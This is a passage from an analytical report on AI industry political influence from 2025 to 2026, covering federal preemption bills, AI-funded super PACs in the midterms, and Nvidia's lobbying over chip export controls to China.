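In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. It would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a national version. It would also have removed a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and part of another that makes them watermark AI-generated images, sound and video. The draft included only voluntary standards for watermarks. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and their laws on civil rights, privacy and consumer harm would have stayed in force.

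Few people liked the draft. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a leading House Democrat undercut it within a week. Public Citizen called it a disastrous proposal "that Big Tech is celebrating". In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought it the best federal plan yet for the most powerful models, but judged that its sweeping override of state laws would leave the public worse off.

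Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks rewriting it and introduced the result on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to the press release reproduced by Capitol Releases, though he still wanted some changes. The sponsors had changed the bill to meet his main objection. This is the clearest case of persuasion in the campaign, and his side had no super PAC money that could explain the change.

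| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in return | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Almost all laws that regulate AI, for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate the development of models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits and licensed verifiers | Sponsors replaced its safety sections in July |
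| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers for disclosure, audits and incident reports | Much the same, plus power to suspend a dangerous model | No vote in the full House |
| FRONTIER Act summary, November 2026 | Only laws that protect the public less than the federal one | To be settled in the full text | Sponsors had not released the text by late November |

The federal rules would be tougher than the state laws in some respects. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, while the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The California and New York laws include no similar power, which resembles the ban on releasing dangerous models that Newsom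 vetoed in 2024.

On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that turns the override into a "floor". Suppose the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, as California's does. Under the July bill, New York would have had to give up its 72-hour deadline. With a floor, New York could keep it, and a state with a 30-day deadline would have to move to 15. A floor would be harder to apply to a state law that is stricter on one point and looser on another, because somebody would have to decide whether it protects the public more overall than the federal one.

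House committees approved 11 AI bills during the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan and members of both parties publicly pressed House leaders to act. In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft, which would also override some state laws. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

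### One set of rules or fifty

The companies reasonably complain that any state can in effect set rules for the whole country, because a developer trains a model once and sells it in every state. Definitions and deadlines also vary from one law to the next. Large firms can pay lawyers to keep up with the differences, but small ones may avoid some states.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, on the assumption that companies would adopt AI faster and earn more. The estimate is therefore of little use for judging the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules, and it depends almost entirely on CCIA's own guesses about adoption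 and productivity.

The patchwork argument is also weakest for the laws the companies have tried hardest to override. New York took much of its wording from California, and Illinois built on both and added an audit. A developer that meets the strictest of the three on each point will mostly meet the others. State laws vary much more on chatbots for children, automated hiring and health care, but the June draft would have left those laws in place while overriding some of the most uniform ones.

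Critics of preemption argue that state laws are the only binding rules on the safety of powerful models in the United States. If Congress overrode them without replacing them, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, only the companies' own promises would remain. Public Citizen adds that the federal government has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections, so even a three-year pause would mean trusting it to act. This objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which contains its own duties and fines. It remains strong against the executive order, which can weaken state laws but cannot impose similar duties on developers.

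As OpenAI argued over SB 1047, state rules have the drawback that most of the expertise on the gravest risks is in federal agencies. Opponents of preemption rarely mention this. Congress could address it without overriding state laws by setting a federal minimum that states could add to, which is roughly the position Trahan has reached.

### Why the White House acted and Congress did not

An executive order needs only the president's signature, so companies that wanted preemption had to convince Trump and a handful of advisers, several of whom had invested in technology companies or knew their owners socially. An override in Congress needs a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans would have needed at least seven Democrats even if all their own senators had agreed, and not all of them did. Many Republicans had governors and attorneys general at home who wanted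 to keep their own laws on children and AI, and a vote to cancel those laws would have been on the record at the next election.

The difference in power also explains why Trump helped the industry less than he appeared to. He could order lawsuits, threaten to withhold grants and tell the FTC to write a statement, but nothing he signed stopped SB 53 from applying. Congress could have stopped it but refused to. The industry's access to Trump got it a quick decision, but only on matters he controlled. This suggests that the companies' gifts will help most with matters one official can settle alone, such as an export licence or a decision to drop a case, and least with a law that hundreds of legislators have to defend to voters.

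Super PAC spending may still influence Congress, but more slowly, by changing who is elected rather than persuading current members. So far, the proposed terms have become less favourable to the industry. In March 2025, OpenAI offered voluntary testing in return for relief from state laws. The leading House bill in November 2026 would require audits and safety plans from the largest developers and leave stricter state laws in place. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill, and CCIA was not among them.

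## Super PACs in the 2026 congressional elections

Eight weeks after senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, some of the moratorium's supporters announced a $100 million super PAC network called Leading the Future. It would back candidates friendly to the AI industry in the 2026 midterms and oppose unfriendly ones. A rival network, Public First, formed within months with significant backing from Anthropic. Both networks copied their method from the cryptocurrency industry.

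### The Fairshake method

Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). It supported friendly candidates in both parties and spent enough against a few opponents for other politicians to notice. It spent $10 million against one of them, Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary, and helped unseat another, Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat sceptical of crypto (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, 2025).

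The method depends mostly on its effect on legislators whom the super PAC never attacks. A fund of $200 million can pay for only 20 attacks of $10 million each, but a senator deciding how to vote does not know whom it will attack. If her voters don't care about crypto, she loses little by voting with the industry but might lose her seat by voting against it. The advertisements need not mention crypto, because legislators know who paid for them. The threat should work less well on a subject that voters do care about, because giving in would also lose a legislator support.

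Fairshake's 2024 results may overstate its influence. The Texas Tribune (2026) counts 53 winners among the 58 congressional candidates on whom crypto super PACs spent money, and CNBC presents a new law on stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency) as the result. But Trump had promised to help crypto and Republicans won both chambers, so Congress might have passed the law anyway. Brown might also have lost without the spending, because he was running in a state that Trump won easily.

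Leading the Future shares some people and donors with Fairshake. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, is also a Fairshake spokesman. Andreessen Horowitz and its executives have given heavily to both networks. Duong (2026) found that the two have spent on a handful of the same races.

### Who pays, and for what

Vlasto used to work for the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and his partner, Zac Moffatt, ran digital campaigning for the Republican Mitt Romney. Leading the Future's launch statement promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. Its announced supporters included Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. Build American AI, a linked nonprofit that does not disclose its donors, pays for policy advertisements, according to Axios' *AI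 industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

The Public First network wants stronger AI safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not go to elections. The gift can still free up money for campaigns, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for public education and spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave the network $1 million. Public First Action does not disclose its other donors, though its head, Brad Carson, told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI and Google.

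| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Super PAC for Democrats** | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| **Super PAC for Republicans** | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| **Non-disclosing nonprofit** | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| **Largest known donors** | Greg and Anna Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million from each household) | Anthropic ($20 million, not for elections) |
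| **Total the network announced** | More than $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| **Industry money its super PACs had reported receiving by July 2026** | $75.1 million | $23.3 million |

The last row is from Tech Influence Watch, a project by the writer Molly White that tracks election filings. The networks announced far larger sums than appear in the filings. Three households gave $25 million each, which accounts for almost all of Leading the Future's $75.1 million, so its other named supporters had given its main super PAC very little by then, if anything. Some of the difference may be in Build American AI, and some was money that a donor promised but did not give. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported the $140 million announcement alongside filings that showed $25 million for the first quarter. A super PAC that wants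 to frighten legislators has a reason to announce the largest figure it can defend, because legislators react to what it might spend.

The public can see even less of where the money goes afterwards. The Intercept found that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A super PAC must report whom it pays, but if it pays a company that passes the money on, the report names that company and not the businesses that finally receive it. A watchdog group alleges that routing the money this way breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions.

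The two networks' stated policies are closer than their advertisements suggest. Both told CNBC that they want some regulation, and both want to protect children online. Vlasto asks for a consistent national framework but denies opposing state laws, and points to his group's support for the final, weaker version of New York's RAISE Act. Carson opposes preemption without safeguards but says preemption would be a natural part of a comprehensive federal law. The networks disagree mainly about how much protection Congress should demand before it overrides the states. The 2025 moratorium and the FRONTIER Act differ on the same point.

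### New York's 12th district

The networks' most expensive race was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat that Democrats were certain to hold. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports nearly $19 million in support for Bores from three AI-focused PACs, and other totals for the race differ by a few million dollars.

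Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote and had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

The race cannot show that the $8 million spent against Bores was more effective than the $15 million spent for him, because Lasher was already the favourite and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put in $10 million to support Lasher. Public First's money may have narrowed Bores's loss, and Leading the Future's may have kept him from winning, but both effects may have been small. Measuring them would require a similar candidate in a similar district without the spending, and there was none.

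Leading the Future spent $8.1 million and ended up with a member of Congress who has pledged to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. Before the vote, Molly White pointed out in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would have little effect on national AI law. She thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg much the same. He said Leading the Future was warning politicians who lead a push for AI regulation without consulting the industry, while Public First was promising them support.

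Leading the Future's position on the RAISE Act supports this reading. It endorsed the law but attacked its sponsor, Bores, largely because he had pushed for a more aggressive version. Since Hochul had already settled New York's policy, the attack makes more sense as a punishment than as an attempt to change that policy.

The effort to punish Bores may have taught other politicians two lessons. He lost, which cautious legislators will remember, but the attack also made him nationally known and drew more than twice as much money in his defence as was spent against him. Bores told Pluribus News that the race showed that AI, once seen as a "minor or latent issue", was at the forefront of politics, according to Arizona Capitol Times. He has an interest in seeing his defeat that way, although Lasher's speech suggests that he, the winner, agreed.

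The Campaign Legal Center objects that a few donors' preferences drown out everyone else's, whichever side the donors are on. The objection is strong in this race, because the donors to the two networks disagreed about Bores but together paid for far more advertising about one state legislator than any ordinary group of Manhattan voters could have.

### Why the win rates looked so good

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First's candidates had won 10 of 11 races. These results reflect the networks' choice of candidates as much as the help they gave them. In the spring, for example, Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to three candidates in reliably Republican districts, according to Fox News, two of whom Trump had already endorsed.

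Money can still matter in a safe seat when several candidates from the same party compete for it. In Texas, American Mission spent about $747,000 on one Republican, Chris Gober, and paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won his crowded primary. Whoever wins such a primary will probably hold the seat for years, so spending there is a cheap way to gain an ally in Congress. The primary win may be some evidence that the network's spending had an effect, but a November win in a safe seat is not.

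Other primaries went badly for the technology groups. Fortune (2026) reported mixed results for AI and crypto groups in Illinois, where Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who still won the Democratic nomination for the Senate. Crypto super PACs also spent $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, who had supported state rules for AI and crypto, but he won a House nomination.

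Support from an AI company that favors tighter rules can evidently embarrass a candidate as easily as support from one that opposes them. In North Carolina, Public First's Democratic arm spent over $1.3 million for Representative Valerie Foushee. Her opponent, Nida Allam, ran an advertisement attacking her for accepting AI-funded help, and linked Anthropic's Claude to US strikes on Iran, according to The Intercept (2026). Foushee won, but by a much smaller margin than in 2022.

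Fairshake's 2026 record shows how much safe seats can raise a win rate. A spokesman claimed success in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were expected to be:

| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Won | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
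| Both together | 84 | 92 | 91% |

Fairshake's candidates won 56 percent of competitive races, about what chance would produce. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went toward candidates who lost. Its largest defeat was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat after the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out.

The share of money that went to winners is a better measure than the share of races won, because it gives more weight to the contests donors cared about most. In White's *Election results*, combined crypto and AI spending on primaries achieved its aim in 80 of 88 seats, but only 72 percent of the money was spent on the winning side.

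### The general election

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, mostly on primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed the filings a few days before the election and found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's primary. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and kept more than $20 million in reserve.

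Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hates data centres and AI. That hostility may be why the money went to safer races, but the network would also have had reason to avoid angering either party if it wanted influence with the next Congress.

Leading the Future's largest spending on a close race went to a candidate who lost. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. When she won the nomination for her late brother Lindsey Graham's seat in August, Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* (2026) called her heavily favoured in a state where Democrats had not won a Senate election since 1998. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the election.

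Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White, a critic of both industries, also thinks they lost, and writes that their own statements give no sign of it. Leading the Future could cite the defeat of Bores and the primary victories of candidates it backed, most of them in safe seats.

Public First's verdict is too strong. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost, so Public First's own candidates did badly as well. The whole country also swung towards the Democrats, whose result was more than four points better than public polls had suggested (Yglesias, 2026, *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*). A Republican who lost might have lost without AI money. The defeats show that the money could not overcome a national swing, but not that it drove voters away.

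In October, Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns against AI money in elections, polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*. But the question described an illegal donation, because super PACs may not give money to candidates. Voters also seldom learn who paid for an advertisement, and AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance in a survey by Blue Rose Research. Dislike of AI money probably helps a candidate who campaigns against it, as Andrews did, more than it hurts the candidates the money supports.

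### The protest inside OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to explain its ties to Leading the Future. On 1 June the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which said that OpenAI had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It said that Greg and Anna Brockman had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI did not direct the group and could not see into its operations. It added that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

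Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes the claimed distance between OpenAI and the super PAC. Lehane advised on setting up Leading the Future, and OpenAI does not deny this. People in AI policy circles think he chose Vlasto to help lead it, and neither organisation denied it when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer by text that four entities funded his work and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say".

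OpenAI replied that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI. Leading the Future said that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Vlasto and Moffatt made all the decisions. Leamer could be partly right even if these denials are literally true. He said Leading the Future funds his group, so some of the Brockmans' $25 million may have reached it that way, and he may have been referring to their money as OpenAI's. His remark that the funders have a say is harder to reconcile with Leading the Future's statement, since he was describing his own employer.

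Leading the Future's positions have also shifted with OpenAI's. OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed the state's much stronger safety bill, SB 315. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act, a year after the two groups had run a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. Transformer sees this as a sign of OpenAI's influence, and it may be, particularly as a group funded by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both bills. But Build American AI backed SB 315 only after it had passed, when support had no downside. Both groups may just have been adjusting to laws they could no longer stop.

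Brockman did not give the second $25 million that Leading the Future expected. The super PAC had said that the couple would give $50 million in all, and told The New York Times in February that the rest would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten days after OpenAI's statement, Brockman told staff in an internal message that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction for people here". The public learned of his decision only at the end of September.

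In July some OpenAI employees together pledged over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes AI industry spending, according to Stan. That is less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans had given to the other side. The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's change of mind, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) also credits employees.

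Staff pressure is probably most of the explanation, but the second payment was already late when employees confronted Lehane in May, so there may be other reasons. Brockman also said in an interview that month that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions, and he may have had doubts since the winter. Still, he told staff that he regretted the effect on the company, and AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. A donation that upsets them can hurt a company more than a friendly vote in Congress helps it. A purely commercial donor would stop giving at that point, and so would someone who believed in the cause but cared more about OpenAI.

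Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was not neutral, since Leading the Future had embarrassed his company all summer, and he spoke before any general election votes had been counted. He was right that the money had not made AI companies popular, but that does not show whether it had made legislators more careful.

### Whether fear changed any votes

Legislators who drop a bill because they fear a super PAC seldom say so, so the evidence has to come from what legislators did after the threat appeared. Most of that evidence counts against fear as the explanation.

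Leading the Future named Illinois as one of its first four states, and AI and crypto groups spent heavily in the state's March primaries. Illinois legislators then passed SB 315 almost unanimously, so the spending appears to have deterred very few of them. They had less reason to fear it than its size suggests, because OpenAI supported the bill and Leading the Future spends mainly on races for Congress.

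Carson told CNBC in July that he was seeing more AI bills in Congress and more discussion of them, which he linked to concern about the abilities of new models. He has an interest in saying so because he runs one of the two networks, but the record supports him. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, and the sponsors of the leading safety bill narrowed its override of state laws in November, after super PACs had spent $79 million. After the June primaries, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who wanted AI safety rules as "far from silenced".

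Leading the Future changed its position more than the legislators did. It first called state laws a patchwork that would hold the country back, but within a year it had endorsed New York's. If fear of the super PAC had been working well, legislators would have been moving towards its original position.

There is some evidence on the other side. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act four months after Leading the Future named New York as another of its first four states. The super PAC's $100 million gave her a reason to avoid a fight before her re-election campaign. But the industry was also lobbying her directly, so the super PAC may have played no part. House leaders also never brought the FRONTIER Act to a vote. Fear of AI money might have contributed, but leaders who wanted to override state laws completely had their own reasons to hold back a bill that did less.

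Public First's money may also have offset some of the threat to legislators. Fairshake faced no rival of its own size in 2024, so a legislator who opposed it had no comparable group to help. A legislator who sponsors an AI safety bill can now expect an attack from one network and help from another, and in New York the help was larger. Reducing the threat may turn out to be Public First's main effect, whether or not its candidates win.

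The threat has also lost some of its force for the next Congress. White argues that super PACs' power over legislators comes largely from fear of their dominance, and that the midterms reduced that fear. The best-known candidate the industry helped defeat has returned to the Senate, and Leading the Future has lost one of its three largest donors. It still has more than $20 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz have shown no sign of stopping their donations. One test of whether the fear persists will be whether, in 2027, legislators who expect a hard primary are less willing than others to sponsor AI bills.

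## Nvidia and US limits on chip exports to China

Nvidia relied mostly on its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to make its case to Trump in person, while other AI companies and investors paid for advertisements in congressional races. Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that train and run large AI models, and the US government decides which of these chips it may sell in China. Officials changed the rules several times between April 2025 and December 2026, sometimes in Nvidia's favour and sometimes against it.

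### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, has limited sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the aim is to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power needed for the most capable military and civilian AI models.

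BIS sorts chips mainly by "total processing performance", the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores about 15,800. Since 2023, data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more have needed a licence for China. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers and kept its score to about 2,400. But the H20 has faster memory than the much more powerful H100, which makes it useful for running trained models.

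### The H20 and the 15 percent share

Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago in early April. NPR reported on 9 April that after the dinner the White House had shelved a plan to restrict the H20 chip, but the same day officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on chips and supplies it could no longer use.

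Nvidia did better in May, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden regulation that would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Morrison Foerster says both allied governments and the industry had protested against the rule, so the decision cannot be credited to Nvidia alone.

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised licences for the H20. They met again on 6 August, and BIS began issuing the licences. Trump then confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. He said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had negotiated the figure down.

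Trump also had a reason to agree that was unrelated to Huang. China had cut its exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the deal to resume those exports.

### The H200 and the GAIN AI Act

Huang also wanted to sell China a version of Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H200. Trump said he might discuss it with President Xi Jinping when they met on 30 October. The Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the trade representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick advised against it, and Trump did not raise it. Nvidia had given $25 million to the White House ballroom that month.

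Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its version of the 2025 defence bill in October. Huang said it would do more harm than the Diffusion Rule, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also opposed it. Microsoft and Amazon reportedly supported it, as did Anthropic. All three buy or rent large numbers of chips and would have had priority over buyers in the embargoed countries. Companies on both sides of the dispute, Nvidia as well as Microsoft and Amazon, had donated to the president's ballroom.

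Huang met Trump and Republican senators on 3 December, and negotiators left the act out of the final bill. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25 percent. The H200 has almost seven times the processing performance of the H20.

### What the shares are worth

A 15 percent share of $10 billion in sales would give the government $1.5 billion, and a 25 percent share would give it $2.5 billion. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when officials stopped the exports, so 15 percent of a similar quarter's sales would have been $690 million. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 once Trump allowed it, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of them in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Fifteen percent of those sales is $7.5 million, which is less than a third of the amount Nvidia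 gave for the ballroom.

Approved sales of more powerful chips are much larger. The Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), which cites records released by a House committee. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the approved chips would bring in about $22 billion, and the government's 25% share would be $5.5 billion.

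Most of that money had not arrived. The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China let in a limited number in August under its own import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

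Nvidia's known gifts of $27 million are worth about 1,100 H200s at the same price. If the gifts had raised the chance of $22 billion in approvals by one percentage point, the expected gain would have been about $165 million in revenue after the government's share. The size of the gifts is therefore weak evidence of whether they worked.

### Whether the government may charge for a licence

The Constitution forbids any "tax or duty" on goods exported from a state. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied that ban to a harbour charge based on cargo value, because a real fee must reflect the cost of a service provided to the exporter. A share of Nvidia's revenue also depends on the value of the goods and is unrelated to the cost of processing a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the government from charging a fee for considering an export licence.

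The administration can answer that the companies agreed to pay, and that it was free to refuse them a licence. Critics reply that the government may not sell an exemption from a security rule, and that a company facing the loss of a whole market has not really volunteered. Under the 1998 test, the critics have the better argument on the 15 percent share, because the payment rises with sales as a tax would.

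Officials collect the 25 percent differently, through a tariff. The H200 is made in Taiwan, and the administration requires the chips to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. In January 2026 Trump put a 25 percent tariff on them as they enter the country, exempting chips that stay in American data centres. The charge is formally an import duty, which the law allows on national security grounds, but it falls mostly on chips that are about to leave again. Nvidia and AMD are best placed to challenge it in court, but they would risk losing their export licences.

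### Huang's argument and the officials who already agreed

Huang argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Programmers who learn Nvidia's software tend to write for its chips, and other countries then adopt what they build. If Nvidia cannot sell in China, he says, Huawei will take the market, use the income to improve its chips and eventually compete abroad. He has called the controls a failure because Nvidia's share of the Chinese market collapsed while Chinese chipmakers improved.

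Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and other former officials replied in a July 2025 letter that the H20 would help China run advanced models, including for its armed forces. A payment to the Treasury doesn't reduce the chip's military usefulness. Opponents of the sales also argue that China intends to replace American chips and will buy them only until it can.

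China's behaviour since then mostly supports the security officials' view. Its government held back purchases its companies wanted to make, as a country determined to avoid dependence would. Huang could answer that years of US controls created that determination, and that sales in 2022 would have worked better. That may be true, but it is a weak reason to expect much from sales now.

Administration officials already disagreed about chip sales to China before Huang's meetings, and his access probably helped those who favored sales win Trump over. Sacks had attacked the Diffusion Rule and said that keeping Nvidia out of China would give Huawei the market there. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, but three months later he opposed selling Blackwell chips to China. Rubio had pushed for tighter technology controls on China as a senator.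 Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

### The remote access rule

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US officials had concluded that Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang (Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026)). Officials suspected Megaspeed of steering Nvidia chips to China. Trump had reportedly chosen not to act on the intelligence (Shanklin's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target* (2026)). Beijing rejected the spying allegations, and the attorney general said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about Alice Huang. Jensen Huang admitted an affair with her and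 resigned on 12 November.

Three days later, BIS (2026) released a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 760 H200s. They also need one to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American-owned company. That exemption protects Nvidia's sales to the large US cloud companies, and the rule also helped Nvidia by formally repealing most of the Diffusion Rule.

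BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The White House seems to have bypassed BIS, which had been hurrying Nvidia's approvals. The Megaspeed scandal may have determined when the rule came out, but officials probably had much of it ready, because it also contains detailed provisions on chip factories that are unrelated to Megaspeed.

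### The 2026 defence bill

In July 2026, before the scandal, lawmakers set out to tighten the controls by adding three measures to the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills 2026).

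The scandal made it harder for them to succeed. In November, lawmakers and advocates said it had made new legislation more likely (The Straits Times, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). That was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the bills to the defense bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), though negotiators had not yet released the final text.

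The ban would hurt Nvidia less than the GAIN AI Act might have. Trump already refuses to allow Blackwell sales to China, and the government could still license the H200 case by case. Nvidia would mainly lose the chance of Trump changing his mind, and Trump would have one less thing to offer Xi.

### What best explains the decisions

| Date | Decision | Gift or meeting beforehand | For Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
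| April 2025 | Licence requirement stops H20 sales | $1 million for the inauguration; Mar-a-Lago dinner | Bad |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed, with a 15 percent share | Meetings on 10 July and 6 August | Good |
| October 2025 | Trump does not offer Blackwell to Xi | $25 million for the ballroom | Bad |
| December 2025 | GAIN AI Act dropped; H200 allowed, with a 25 percent share | Meeting on 3 December | Good |
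| November 2026 | Remote access rule | White House meeting on 29 September | Mostly bad |

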